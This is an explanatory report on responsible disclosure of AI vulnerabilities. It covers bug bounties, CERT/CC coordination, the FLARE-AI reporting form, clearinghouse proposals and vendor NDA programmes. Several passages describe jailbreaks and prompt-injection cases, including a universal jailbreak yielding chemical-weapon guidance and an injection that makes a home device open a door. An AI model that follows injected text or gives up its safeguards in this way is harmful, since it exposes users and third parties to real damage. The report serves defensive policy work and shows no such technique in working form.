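# Responsible Disclosure and Ethical Testing in AI Vulnerability Research

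## AI vulnerabilities and the disclosure rules inherited from software security

AI vulnerability research is the testing of AI systems for weaknesses that could lead to harm, such as a chatbot leaking private data or explaining how to build a weapon. Much of this work happens outside the companies that build the systems, in universities, nonprofits and security firms, or in people's spare time. Responsible disclosure is the set of norms for handling a finding, including whom to tell, how long to keep quiet and how much to publish. Most of these norms come from software security, which developed them over some thirty years, and they fit AI systems only in part.

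In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, tried to report a universal jailbreak he had found for a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against misuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws, excludes problems with the model itself and refers finders to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and enclosed screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). This is his own account, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him.

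His remaining options all had drawbacks. Posting on social media would have put pressure on the company, but also given the technique to anyone who wanted chemical weapons advice. He could have warned other developers, whose models might have had the same weakness, but he would have had to find the right person at each company. He could also have gone to a public coordinating body or kept the finding to himself.

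### What testers find

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, defines terms that testers and companies tend to confuse. A flaw, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone or something violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability have identical definitions, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but hazard comes from safety engineering and vulnerability from software security.

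In practice, a flaw is a vulnerability if someone could exploit it to cause harm. Whether someone could do so is one of the first questions on the form, along with whether the flaw has already caused harm. If a medical chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose, that is a hazard. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. If a stranger can cause the chatbot to give the wrong dose, the chatbot has a vulnerability.

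Findings in AI products fall into four main kinds, and for each it helps to ask who causes the harm and who suffers it.

Some AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs in the websites, login systems and code repositories that AI companies run. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how researchers at the startup Hacktron AI exploited a flaw in the forum software that OpenAI uses and gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They proved their access by submitting a proposed code change, did not look through sensitive material, and reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty. OpenAI fixed it, and the case required no new disclosure rules.

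Prompt injection is specific to AI. An attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows it as an instruction. Mezha's *Google платитиме до $30 000 за виявлення багів у штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian report on Google's AI bounty, repeats the company's example of an attacker making a Google Home device open a door without the user's knowledge. The mechanism is new, but it still involves an attacker and an unwitting customer.

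In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The model gives the user what they asked for, and any victims are outside the conversation. A company that thinks of security as protecting its customers and its own property may therefore see no security problem.

The fourth kind is harmful behavior without any attacker, as when a model invents a court case or encourages a user's delusion. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls these behavioral flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term security vulnerability for reproducible problems that people widely agree are undesirable, that malicious actors could soon use to do concrete harm, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks in this class, along with weaknesses that bear on high-priority dangers such as biological weapons. It treats most other weaknesses in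 safeguards as behavioral flaws, so a jailbreak can fall into either class.

Companies set a different boundary for what can be reported. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and counted how often the policies listed each type of problem as eligible or ineligible for reporting.

| Type of problem | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope |
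|---|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals (data access, authorization and similar) | 29 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI problems at all, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Vendors mostly accept findings that resemble software security flaws and often reject those that do not.

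### How software security reached its settlement

Until well into the 1990s, software vendors often ignored people who reported flaws in their products, or threatened them with legal action. Vendors had little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that nobody else knew about, and users could not protect themselves against it. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. This embarrassed vendors into action and warned users, but attackers read the same lists. Some researchers still publish this way. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who has a long public quarrel with Microsoft, has released another Windows flaw without warning the company.

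In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC acts as an intermediary between the people who find flaws and the vendors. It takes in reports, contacts every vendor whose product has the flaw, brokers the fixes and then publishes an advisory. Until the advisory appears, the parties observe an embargo, an agreed period of keeping the flaw from the public. This practice, in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix and then publishes, is called coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a hard-won compromise and point out that under it no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh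 and Kaffee, 2024) describes the systems that have developed around it, including CVE, a shared catalogue that gives each vulnerability a number, and CVSS, a common scale for severity.

CERT/CC has begun to handle jailbreaks too. Dave Kuszmar found one in ChatGPT-4o in November 2024. SC Media reports that he tried and failed to reach OpenAI directly, and heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that the company referred him to the platform Bugcrowd. He then went to CERT/CC, which reproduced the jailbreak. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), OpenAI received notice on December 16, 2024. CERT/CC published the advisory 45 days later, on January 30, 2025, and reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. The coordinator got an answer after the researcher had failed to get one himself, though one case proves little.

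An embargo without an end date leaves the vendor in control, so researchers began to set deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the norm. If the vendor has not fixed the flaw by then, the finder publishes the details. Around January 2020, the team said vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported by the deadline, according to Security Magazine. The rate is probably lower across the whole system, since few finders have Google's name behind them. Other teams, including Facebook's internal researchers, copied the rule, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that this was partly to get more users to install patches.

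Those terms are now tightening. Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days, and its deadline will fall to 60 days from February 2, 2027 and 30 days from January 3, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* dates the announcement to November 13, 2026. Project Zero argues that language models make an attacker more likely to find the same bug during the embargo, and that they let attackers turn a patch into a working attack almost at once. Anthropic will also move to 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest when it reports flaws to others from January 1, 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the change does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report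 to Anthropic.

Some evidence supports the worry about rediscovery. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that duplicate reports to the company's main bounty programme are at 15 times their 2023 level. This means honest researchers are finding the same flaws more often, and attackers have access to many of the same tools. Embargoes also leak. Hackaday describes two, over flaws in PHP and Java, that ended early in successive months. The objection to shorter deadlines is that someone still has to write the fixes. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

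Vendors face deadlines set by outsiders, but they have also made commitments of their own, starting with the disclosure policy, an organization's published rules for receiving reports. The policy gives a contact address, lists which products and problems are in scope, and often commits the vendor to reply within a set time. Google says its part is to respond promptly and fix the flaw in a sensible time, in return for reasonable notice before the finder publishes. A bug bounty pays finders for reports, which brings in more of them and gives finders a legal alternative to selling the flaw to someone who would use it. Bounties also give vendors leverage, because they can attach conditions to the payment, such as silence about the flaw.

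Safe harbor is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the stated rules. Without it, the testing that uncovers a flaw may breach the company's terms of use, so reporting the flaw can amount to admitting a violation. AI vendors have adopted these practices unevenly. Piao and colleagues found that 40% run a bug bounty, about 16% have a disclosure policy without payment, and 36% offer no public reporting channel.

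### Where AI systems strain the settlement

Some security researchers doubt that AI needs separate treatment. Piao and colleagues set out the argument that an attack should be judged by whether it violates a security property, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability regardless of the mechanism. This seems right for ordinary bugs and most prompt injection, and vendors accept those findings at high rates, which suggests that many of them agree. The argument is much less useful for jailbreaks and for harmful behavior without an attacker, which often involve no data leak or account takeover.

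The first practical difficulty is reproducing the problem. A typical software bug produces the same failure each time under the same conditions, so a short list of steps is enough to prove it exists. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a jailbreak has a one-in-twenty chance of working on each independent try, a company reviewer who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95 to the fifth power), while an attacker who tries it a hundred times is over 99% likely to succeed at least once. A useful report therefore needs to include a success rate and a number of trials, as does a claim that the company has fixed the problem. *Building Trust* (2024) similarly argues that problems in AI models have to meet standards of statistical validity. Disclosure policies do not yet account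 for this. Five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied gave lack of reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI findings.

A second difficulty is that one technique may work on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) documents two such jailbreaks. (Whether a jailbreak is universal is a separate question, about the range of harmful requests it unlocks.) Software products can share flaws too, but usually because they share a component. When the flaw is in Java, Java's maintainers write one fix and everyone downstream has to install it. That can be slow, and Willis calls the delay before downstream vendors ship such a fix the "upstream patch gap". AI models may have no upstream maintainer to write a fix. The companies have trained separate models that happen to fail in the same way, and each has to find its own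 remedy. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to notify every company separately, on forms that require different information.

Vendors disagree about what counts as a flaw in an AI model. A program that writes past the end of its memory buffer is faulty under anyone's rules, but a model that explains how to pick a lock may violate one company's content policy and comply with another's. Seven vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded certain AI findings because they considered the model to be behaving as expected. In a statement that CERT/CC published, the Chinese developer DeepSeek similarly classed a reported problem as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Cattell and colleagues argue that the existing system has no precedent for judging such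 flaws. They propose a parallel catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures, and *Building Trust* proposes one under nearly the same name. A catalogue would give each flaw a number, but someone would still have to decide whose policy a model must meet.

Repair works differently too. A software developer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and test the result, but nobody can identify the lines in a language model that make it vulnerable to a particular jailbreak. The company may retrain the model, but more often it trains a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A classifier can miss a reworded version of the attack, and it can block harmless questions that resemble it. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods block a whole class of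 jailbreaks after a few examples. A company that runs its model on its own servers has one advantage over a software vendor, because a new classifier covers every user at once without anyone having to install it.

That advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private hardware and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded or force their owners to update. An embargo, which in software gives developers time to get a fix to users, can protect the next version of the model, but the old one stays vulnerable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

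## The view that researchers and developers should coordinate disclosure

Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept that the process is harder to apply to AI systems, and they want to adapt it. They would keep the temporary embargo and extend it to every affected developer.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue mainly that no single party knows enough to handle a jailbreak well. The person who finds one knows that it works, but usually cannot tell why, or which other models share the weakness. The developer can examine its own model, but only after hearing about the jailbreak. Users and governments often don't know about it, so they cannot judge how often safeguards fail.

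Developers seem to need the outside help. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that people could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Outside pressure may also speed up repairs. Longpre and colleagues cite research on software in which disclosure by third parties greatly accelerated the release of patches. That result may only partly apply to AI models, because developers repair them differently.

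### Judging a model by its own description

The finder and the developer have to agree that something is wrong before anyone can coordinate a fix. The CVE catalogue covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it leaves out most biased or hateful output. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* instead proposes defining a flaw as unexpected behavior that falls outside the intent and scope given in the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its limits.

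Intent is what the developer promises, with numbers where possible. For example, a developer might promise that its malware detector will have a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% for each large customer. A single missed file is consistent with that promise, so a customer would have to show a higher miss rate, such as 20%, to establish a flaw. The scope lists the problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year, so that nobody wastes time reporting them.

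Failure rates matter because machine learning models make mistakes in normal operation. The developer of a spam filter learns very little from a report of one missed email, but needs to fix the filter if someone reports an easy way to get any email through. Statistics can still mislead, because a critic can make a sound model look biased by picking its worst answers out of thousands, and a developer can dismiss a valid report by citing internal figures that nobody outside can check.

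Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle such disputes. The finder submits the inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the evidence supports the claim, then whether the behavior is in scope and violates the stated intent. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the panel. The developer can show the panel confidential data without releasing it to the finder, and if the data does not refute the report, the panel can recognize the flaw and start the repair process. Software security has similar arrangements. MITRE, the US nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue, handles disputes over entries, and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation.

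One objection is that developers write the model cards used to judge reported flaws, so a developer could put every jailbreak out of scope by describing its chatbot as having no protections. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which adds a purpose to the card once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. The panel can also recommend publishing a serious problem that falls outside the card. But the paper does not set a threshold for common use, and it acknowledges that model cards have no common standard.

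Cattell and colleagues planned a trial of the process for DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference. Participants received detailed model cards and wrote statistical reports on flaws, and independent experts mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. Because the developers involved had agreed to respond, the event is weaker evidence about how the process would work with a developer who had not.

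### Reaching everyone who can act

Even an undisputed flaw may affect companies the finder has never heard of. A pharmacy's chatbot might run on one company's model, through a second company's cloud service, inside a third company's app. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize proposals for addressing this problem from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors with backgrounds in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy.

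The paper is mainly about third-party evaluators, who test a system without any contract with its provider. (First-party evaluators work for the provider, and second-party evaluators are its contractors.) Many third-party evaluators report nothing, or tell only one developer, because they lack legal protection and a clear place to send reports.

Longpre and Appel ask evaluators to fill in a standard report that identifies the system and lists the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and the frequency of bad outputs. Developers would offer safe harbor unless they had evidence that an evaluator broke the testing rules. They would also set up a reporting interface rather than rely on an email address, which does not let an anonymous finder stay in touch while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw.

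The paper's largest proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to the affected model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, and, after a delay, to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long the embargo lasts and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early publication is more dangerous when several systems share a flaw, because some companies may have a fix ready while others do not.

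### FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers in the group tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team identified five design problems from this work, each of which FLARE-AI tries to address.

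| Problem | Main findings | Response in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and understand | Many AI researchers did not know about existing routes, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic; 3 of 12 systems allow anonymous reports | A directory of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories clash | Some systems take only incidents or only vulnerabilities, and lists of harms differ | All flaws are in scope, and early questions sort them |
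| Forms collect different information | Forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE's), and most omit details such as the model version | Six required fields, with up to 30 for those who want to give more |
| Recipients rarely share reports | 8 of 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organizations, but no common format | One machine-readable report that can go to many recipients |
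| Some evidence is illegal to hold | Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | A check at the start, with referral to the proper authorities |

The survey covered only three AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), all of which have some kind of reporting form. Since many vendors have no public channel, these figures probably understate how hard reporting is in general.

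The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the ordinary submission, because even sending such evidence may be a crime. The answers to the other two determine the report's type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions come later.

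In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system and can leave contact details. In later steps, the reporter selects the kinds of harm and then writes a description. The team chose this order so that the categories would guide the description. Severity has separate scales for individuals and society, because a problem such as subtle misinformation may be minor for one user but serious across millions. The reporter can also add instructions for reproducing the flaw, attach evidence, and say which policy the behavior may violate, with links to the relevant developer's policies.

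Another field records any publication plans. Recipients told the team that they need this information to decide which reports to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's existing forms collect it.

In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the finished report or sends it to recipients that the software suggests based on the earlier answers. The report is sent by official email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so the reporter decides who receives the finding. Someone still has to verify the finding and negotiate an embargo.

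Longpre and colleagues write that several organizations have committed to connect to FLARE-AI. They developed the system with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models), the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these collaborators have not necessarily all committed to receive reports. CERT/CC is the clearest case, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as routing submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Committing to receive reports does not oblige an organization to fix the problems reported.

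The evidence so far supports the team's account of the problem better than its proposed solution. Trial sessions uncovered confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list those questions as future work.

### From a shared form to a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to do much more than forward reports. They expect this to take time, so they start with four measures that developers could adopt now:

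- Confidentiality agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow a general account after a fix or a set period. They would also let finders notify governments and other affected developers.
- Developers would publish the rubric they use to judge whether a jailbreak is severe, ideally with an independent appeal.
- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and cyberattacks. Some current programmes run for only a month or two and target very specific attacks.
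- Developers would regularly share jailbreak data and defenses. An agreement for this already exists through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want its members to publish how much they use it.

In the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it has checked. It would grade every report against one standard and have outside specialists confirm whether the outputs are dangerous. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help developers share defenses, for example by hosting data for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release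 statistics on how often each model fails and how long each fix takes.

The statistics may be the most useful part for anyone outside the industry. A government currently has little way to tell whether a developer fixes jailbreaks in days or leaves them for months.

Among supporters of coordinated disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want identity checks, while Longpre and Appel want anonymous reporting. Identity checks seem reasonable for someone submitting a working method for getting weapons advice from a model, but a researcher who fears losing an account has good reason to stay anonymous. A clearinghouse could perhaps verify a researcher's name and withhold it from developers.

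Security is a harder problem. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing nothing, but a clearinghouse that tests jailbreaks and hosts training data would have to store a great deal.

### The UK's cautious support

In 2025, two UK government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave qualified support to this approach in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a post about adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The post uses the term "safeguard bypass" for what most researchers would call a jailbreak, and discusses both bounty and disclosure programmes for reporting one.

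They started with the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a basic guide for organizations that want to receive reports of security flaws. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also drew on AISI's safeguard evaluations and its experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

Under the recommendations, a programme should have a clear scope so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with any weaknesses it finds before opening the programme to the public. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

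The two bodies also cautioned that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, that a developer without mature security processes may mishandle the reports it receives, and that running a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, which is the problem a clearinghouse is supposed to solve.

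### One jailbreak and three developers

A hypothetical case shows how the proposals would work together. Suppose a clearinghouse exists and a researcher, Leila, finds a universal jailbreak in a model from a company called Aster. She tries it on models from two other companies, Birch and Cedar. In 50 attempts on each model, it works 20 times on Aster's, 12 times on Birch's and 30 times on Cedar's. She stops testing once she has enough evidence, and she shows the technique to nobody else.

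On day 0, Leila sends one report to the clearinghouse through a secure channel. It includes the model versions, the dates, the number of attempts and successes, and her plan to publish. She must then keep the technique secret during the embargo and answer questions.

The clearinghouse gives the report an identifier, checks who she is and reproduces the jailbreak on all three models. A chemist confirms that the outputs would help someone build a weapon. On day 5, the clearinghouse notifies the three developers and a government contact, and sets publication for day 50. That gives the developers 45 days, the same interval CERT/CC allowed in the ChatGPT-4o case. The clearinghouse notifies everyone at the same time because an early fix at Aster might alert attackers to a jailbreak that still works on Birch's and Cedar's models.

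Each developer now has to acknowledge the report, name a contact, investigate and keep the clearinghouse informed. Each also has to leave Leila's accounts alone if she followed the testing rules.

Aster trains a classifier that blocks the jailbreak by day 12 and shares its training examples through the clearinghouse. Birch rejects the report, arguing that its model is for expert users and is behaving as intended. Leila appeals. An independent panel reads Birch's model card, finds a promise to refuse requests for help with weapons, and rules against the company on day 20. Birch has a fix by day 40.

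Cedar's first classifier also blocks ordinary chemistry homework. The company shows the clearinghouse its test results and asks for two more weeks. After consulting Leila and warning the other two companies, the clearinghouse agrees to move publication to day 64, and Cedar finishes on day 60.

Before accepting any of these fixes, the clearinghouse needs to know how thoroughly the developer tested it. Suppose Cedar reports 200 independent attempts without a success. A jailbreak that still works 1.5% of the time would fail all 200 attempts in about one in 20 such tests, and an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The clearinghouse therefore asks for 3,000 attempts. If all of them fail, it can be reasonably confident that the success rate is below 0.1%, which reduces the attacker's chance to under 10%. This result applies only to the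 versions of the jailbreak that Cedar tried.

On day 64, Leila publishes a general account that names the affected models and describes the type of weakness. She leaves out the working prompts and the dangerous outputs, since a variation might still succeed. The clearinghouse credits her in an advisory, pays the bounty and adds three entries to its statistics. The fixes took 7, 35 and 55 days from the notice on day 5.

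### When a developer stays out

If Cedar never replies, the clearinghouse cannot make it investigate, and a panel ruling means little to a company that never agreed to the panel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage, and their own clearinghouse depends on this too.

In software, a finder who gets no response from the developer publishes the details at the deadline. That threat is weaker with AI models, because if a jailbreak unlocks help with chemical weapons, a responsible finder will not release a working version, and Cedar knows it. Cedar may also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove that its developer was negligent. If the clearinghouse publishes statistics only for its members, a developer that joins may also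 look worse than one that stays out.

The developers most visible in these efforts had mostly been cooperating already. OpenAI and Anthropic helped with FLARE-AI, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with the same two companies. Longpre and colleagues also consulted Google and Meta, but not xAI, which had sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

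Supporters can reply that coordination is worth having even if some developers refuse. Aster and Birch still fix their models, which makes their users safer. Cedar still gets the warning, because a clearinghouse can send a report without the recipient's agreement. The advisory can also include the fact that Cedar's model is vulnerable and that the company did not respond, without revealing the method, so that customers and regulators can act.

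One recent case suggests that outside pressure works. The US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of launch, and Anthropic then opened a disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, share it with other affected developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company has no equivalent programme for CBRN jailbreaks, and they think this is because it faced less pressure over them. This single case also suggests that companies may do little without such pressure. Being named in an advisory would probably matter to a developer that sells to governments and large businesses, but it might not matter much to one that is content with a reputation for weak safeguards.

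The stronger reply is that participation could be made mandatory. Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. But these rules were written for software. Several AI vendors' disclosure policies already exclude jailbreaks, and a company could satisfy the rules with a policy that does the same. A law meant to get Cedar to participate would have to cover jailbreaks explicitly.

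## The view that developers should control reports and keep them confidential

Large AI developers generally want outsiders to report flaws, but some want far more control over the reports than coordinated disclosure gives them. On this view, the developer should choose who may test for the most dangerous flaws, decide what counts as a finding, set the payment, and keep the technique secret for as long as it thinks necessary. No company takes this position on every kind of flaw. Anthropic, for example, makes participants in its programme for jailbreaks related to biological weapons sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal their findings, but reportedly doesn't require one in its programme for jailbreaks related to hacking.

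### Why developers want confidentiality

A jailbreak report can be dangerous in itself because it usually contains a working prompt and the harmful answer it produced, and a leak would give an attacker both. Anthropic takes this into account in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, where one of four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on that measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating.

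*AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study by the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, warns that in the longer term, as models become more capable, the accidents and harmful knowledge that come from public testing may outweigh its benefits. The study still recommends trying bounties, and it prefers a design in which the organizers publish every submission they consider safe.

The argument is convincing for working prompts and dangerous outputs, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep those confidential too. The disagreement is about less sensitive information, such as the fact that a model failed, the general type of weakness, and how long the company took to respond.

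Developers also argue that many problems with a model's output have no discrete fix. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, and partly because it may never be able to prevent them completely. OpenAI (2026) applies similar reasoning in its newer Safety Bug Bounty, which may reward reports of problems outside the listed categories if they include "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A company that doesn't know when it will have a fix has difficulty agreeing to a publication date that depends on one.

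Even an imperfect fix can be useful. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks to test its classifiers, which would make little sense if it could not improve them. And if a weakness cannot be fixed, secrecy protects the public only until someone else finds it.

A more practical concern is that an open jailbreak programme may attract more reports than a company can check, because anyone can type a prompt into a chatbot. Google says the average report to its main bounty is three times as long as in 2023, now that researchers use AI agents to write reports as well as find flaws. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical or false reports that come from automated scanners or AI, and it requires a working proof of concept. Biological jailbreaks probably take longer to judge than ordinary bugs, because someone with the right training has to decide whether the model's answer is correct.

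In 2022, OpenAI ran a public contest for feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs. It received 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credit for using its models. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, but mainly blamed the contest's design and suggested asking each entrant for several examples of the same issue in future. The contest is therefore better evidence for stricter submission rules than for closed programmes.

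Finally, developers can use paid programmes to compete with illicit buyers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which sets the rules for its biology programme, lists among its aims giving people an incentive to report publicly available jailbreaks through "one central legitimate channel". Money seems to attract testers. Rethink Priorities estimates that traditional bug bounties draw roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. It is much harder to tell whether the money draws anyone away from criminal buyers, because they do not publish their prices. An NDA adds little here, since a contract is unlikely to stop people who are willing to sell weapons advice.

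### What the programmes offer

The rules vary between companies, but they vary even more between types of flaw.

| Programme | Scope | Entry | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, account integrity; jailbreaks excluded | Public | $250 to $7,500 | No rule in the launch announcement |
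| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | By application | Up to $50,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (raised November 2026) | Ordinary security flaws | Public | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | With OpenAI's authorization, under the original rules |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | By application | Up to $35,000 | NDA; needs consent even after a fix |
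| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Public | No amount in the launch announcement | Reportedly no NDA; finder coordinates timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic security bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks excluded | Public | Varies; $100 for some minor reports | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Google AI bounty | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft and similar; jailbreaks excluded | Public | Up to $20,000 before bonuses | After reasonable notice |
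| Meta (July 2025) | Privacy and security issues only | – | – | – |
| xAI (July 2025) | No bounty for universal jailbreaks | Email address for model problems | None for jailbreaks | – |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers abuse and safety risks that do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. The main example is a prompt injection that hijacks an agent (an AI system that acts on a user's behalf) and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI does not want reports of jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. It occasionally runs private campaigns for more serious harms.

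In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of those campaigns, its biology bounty, into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA.

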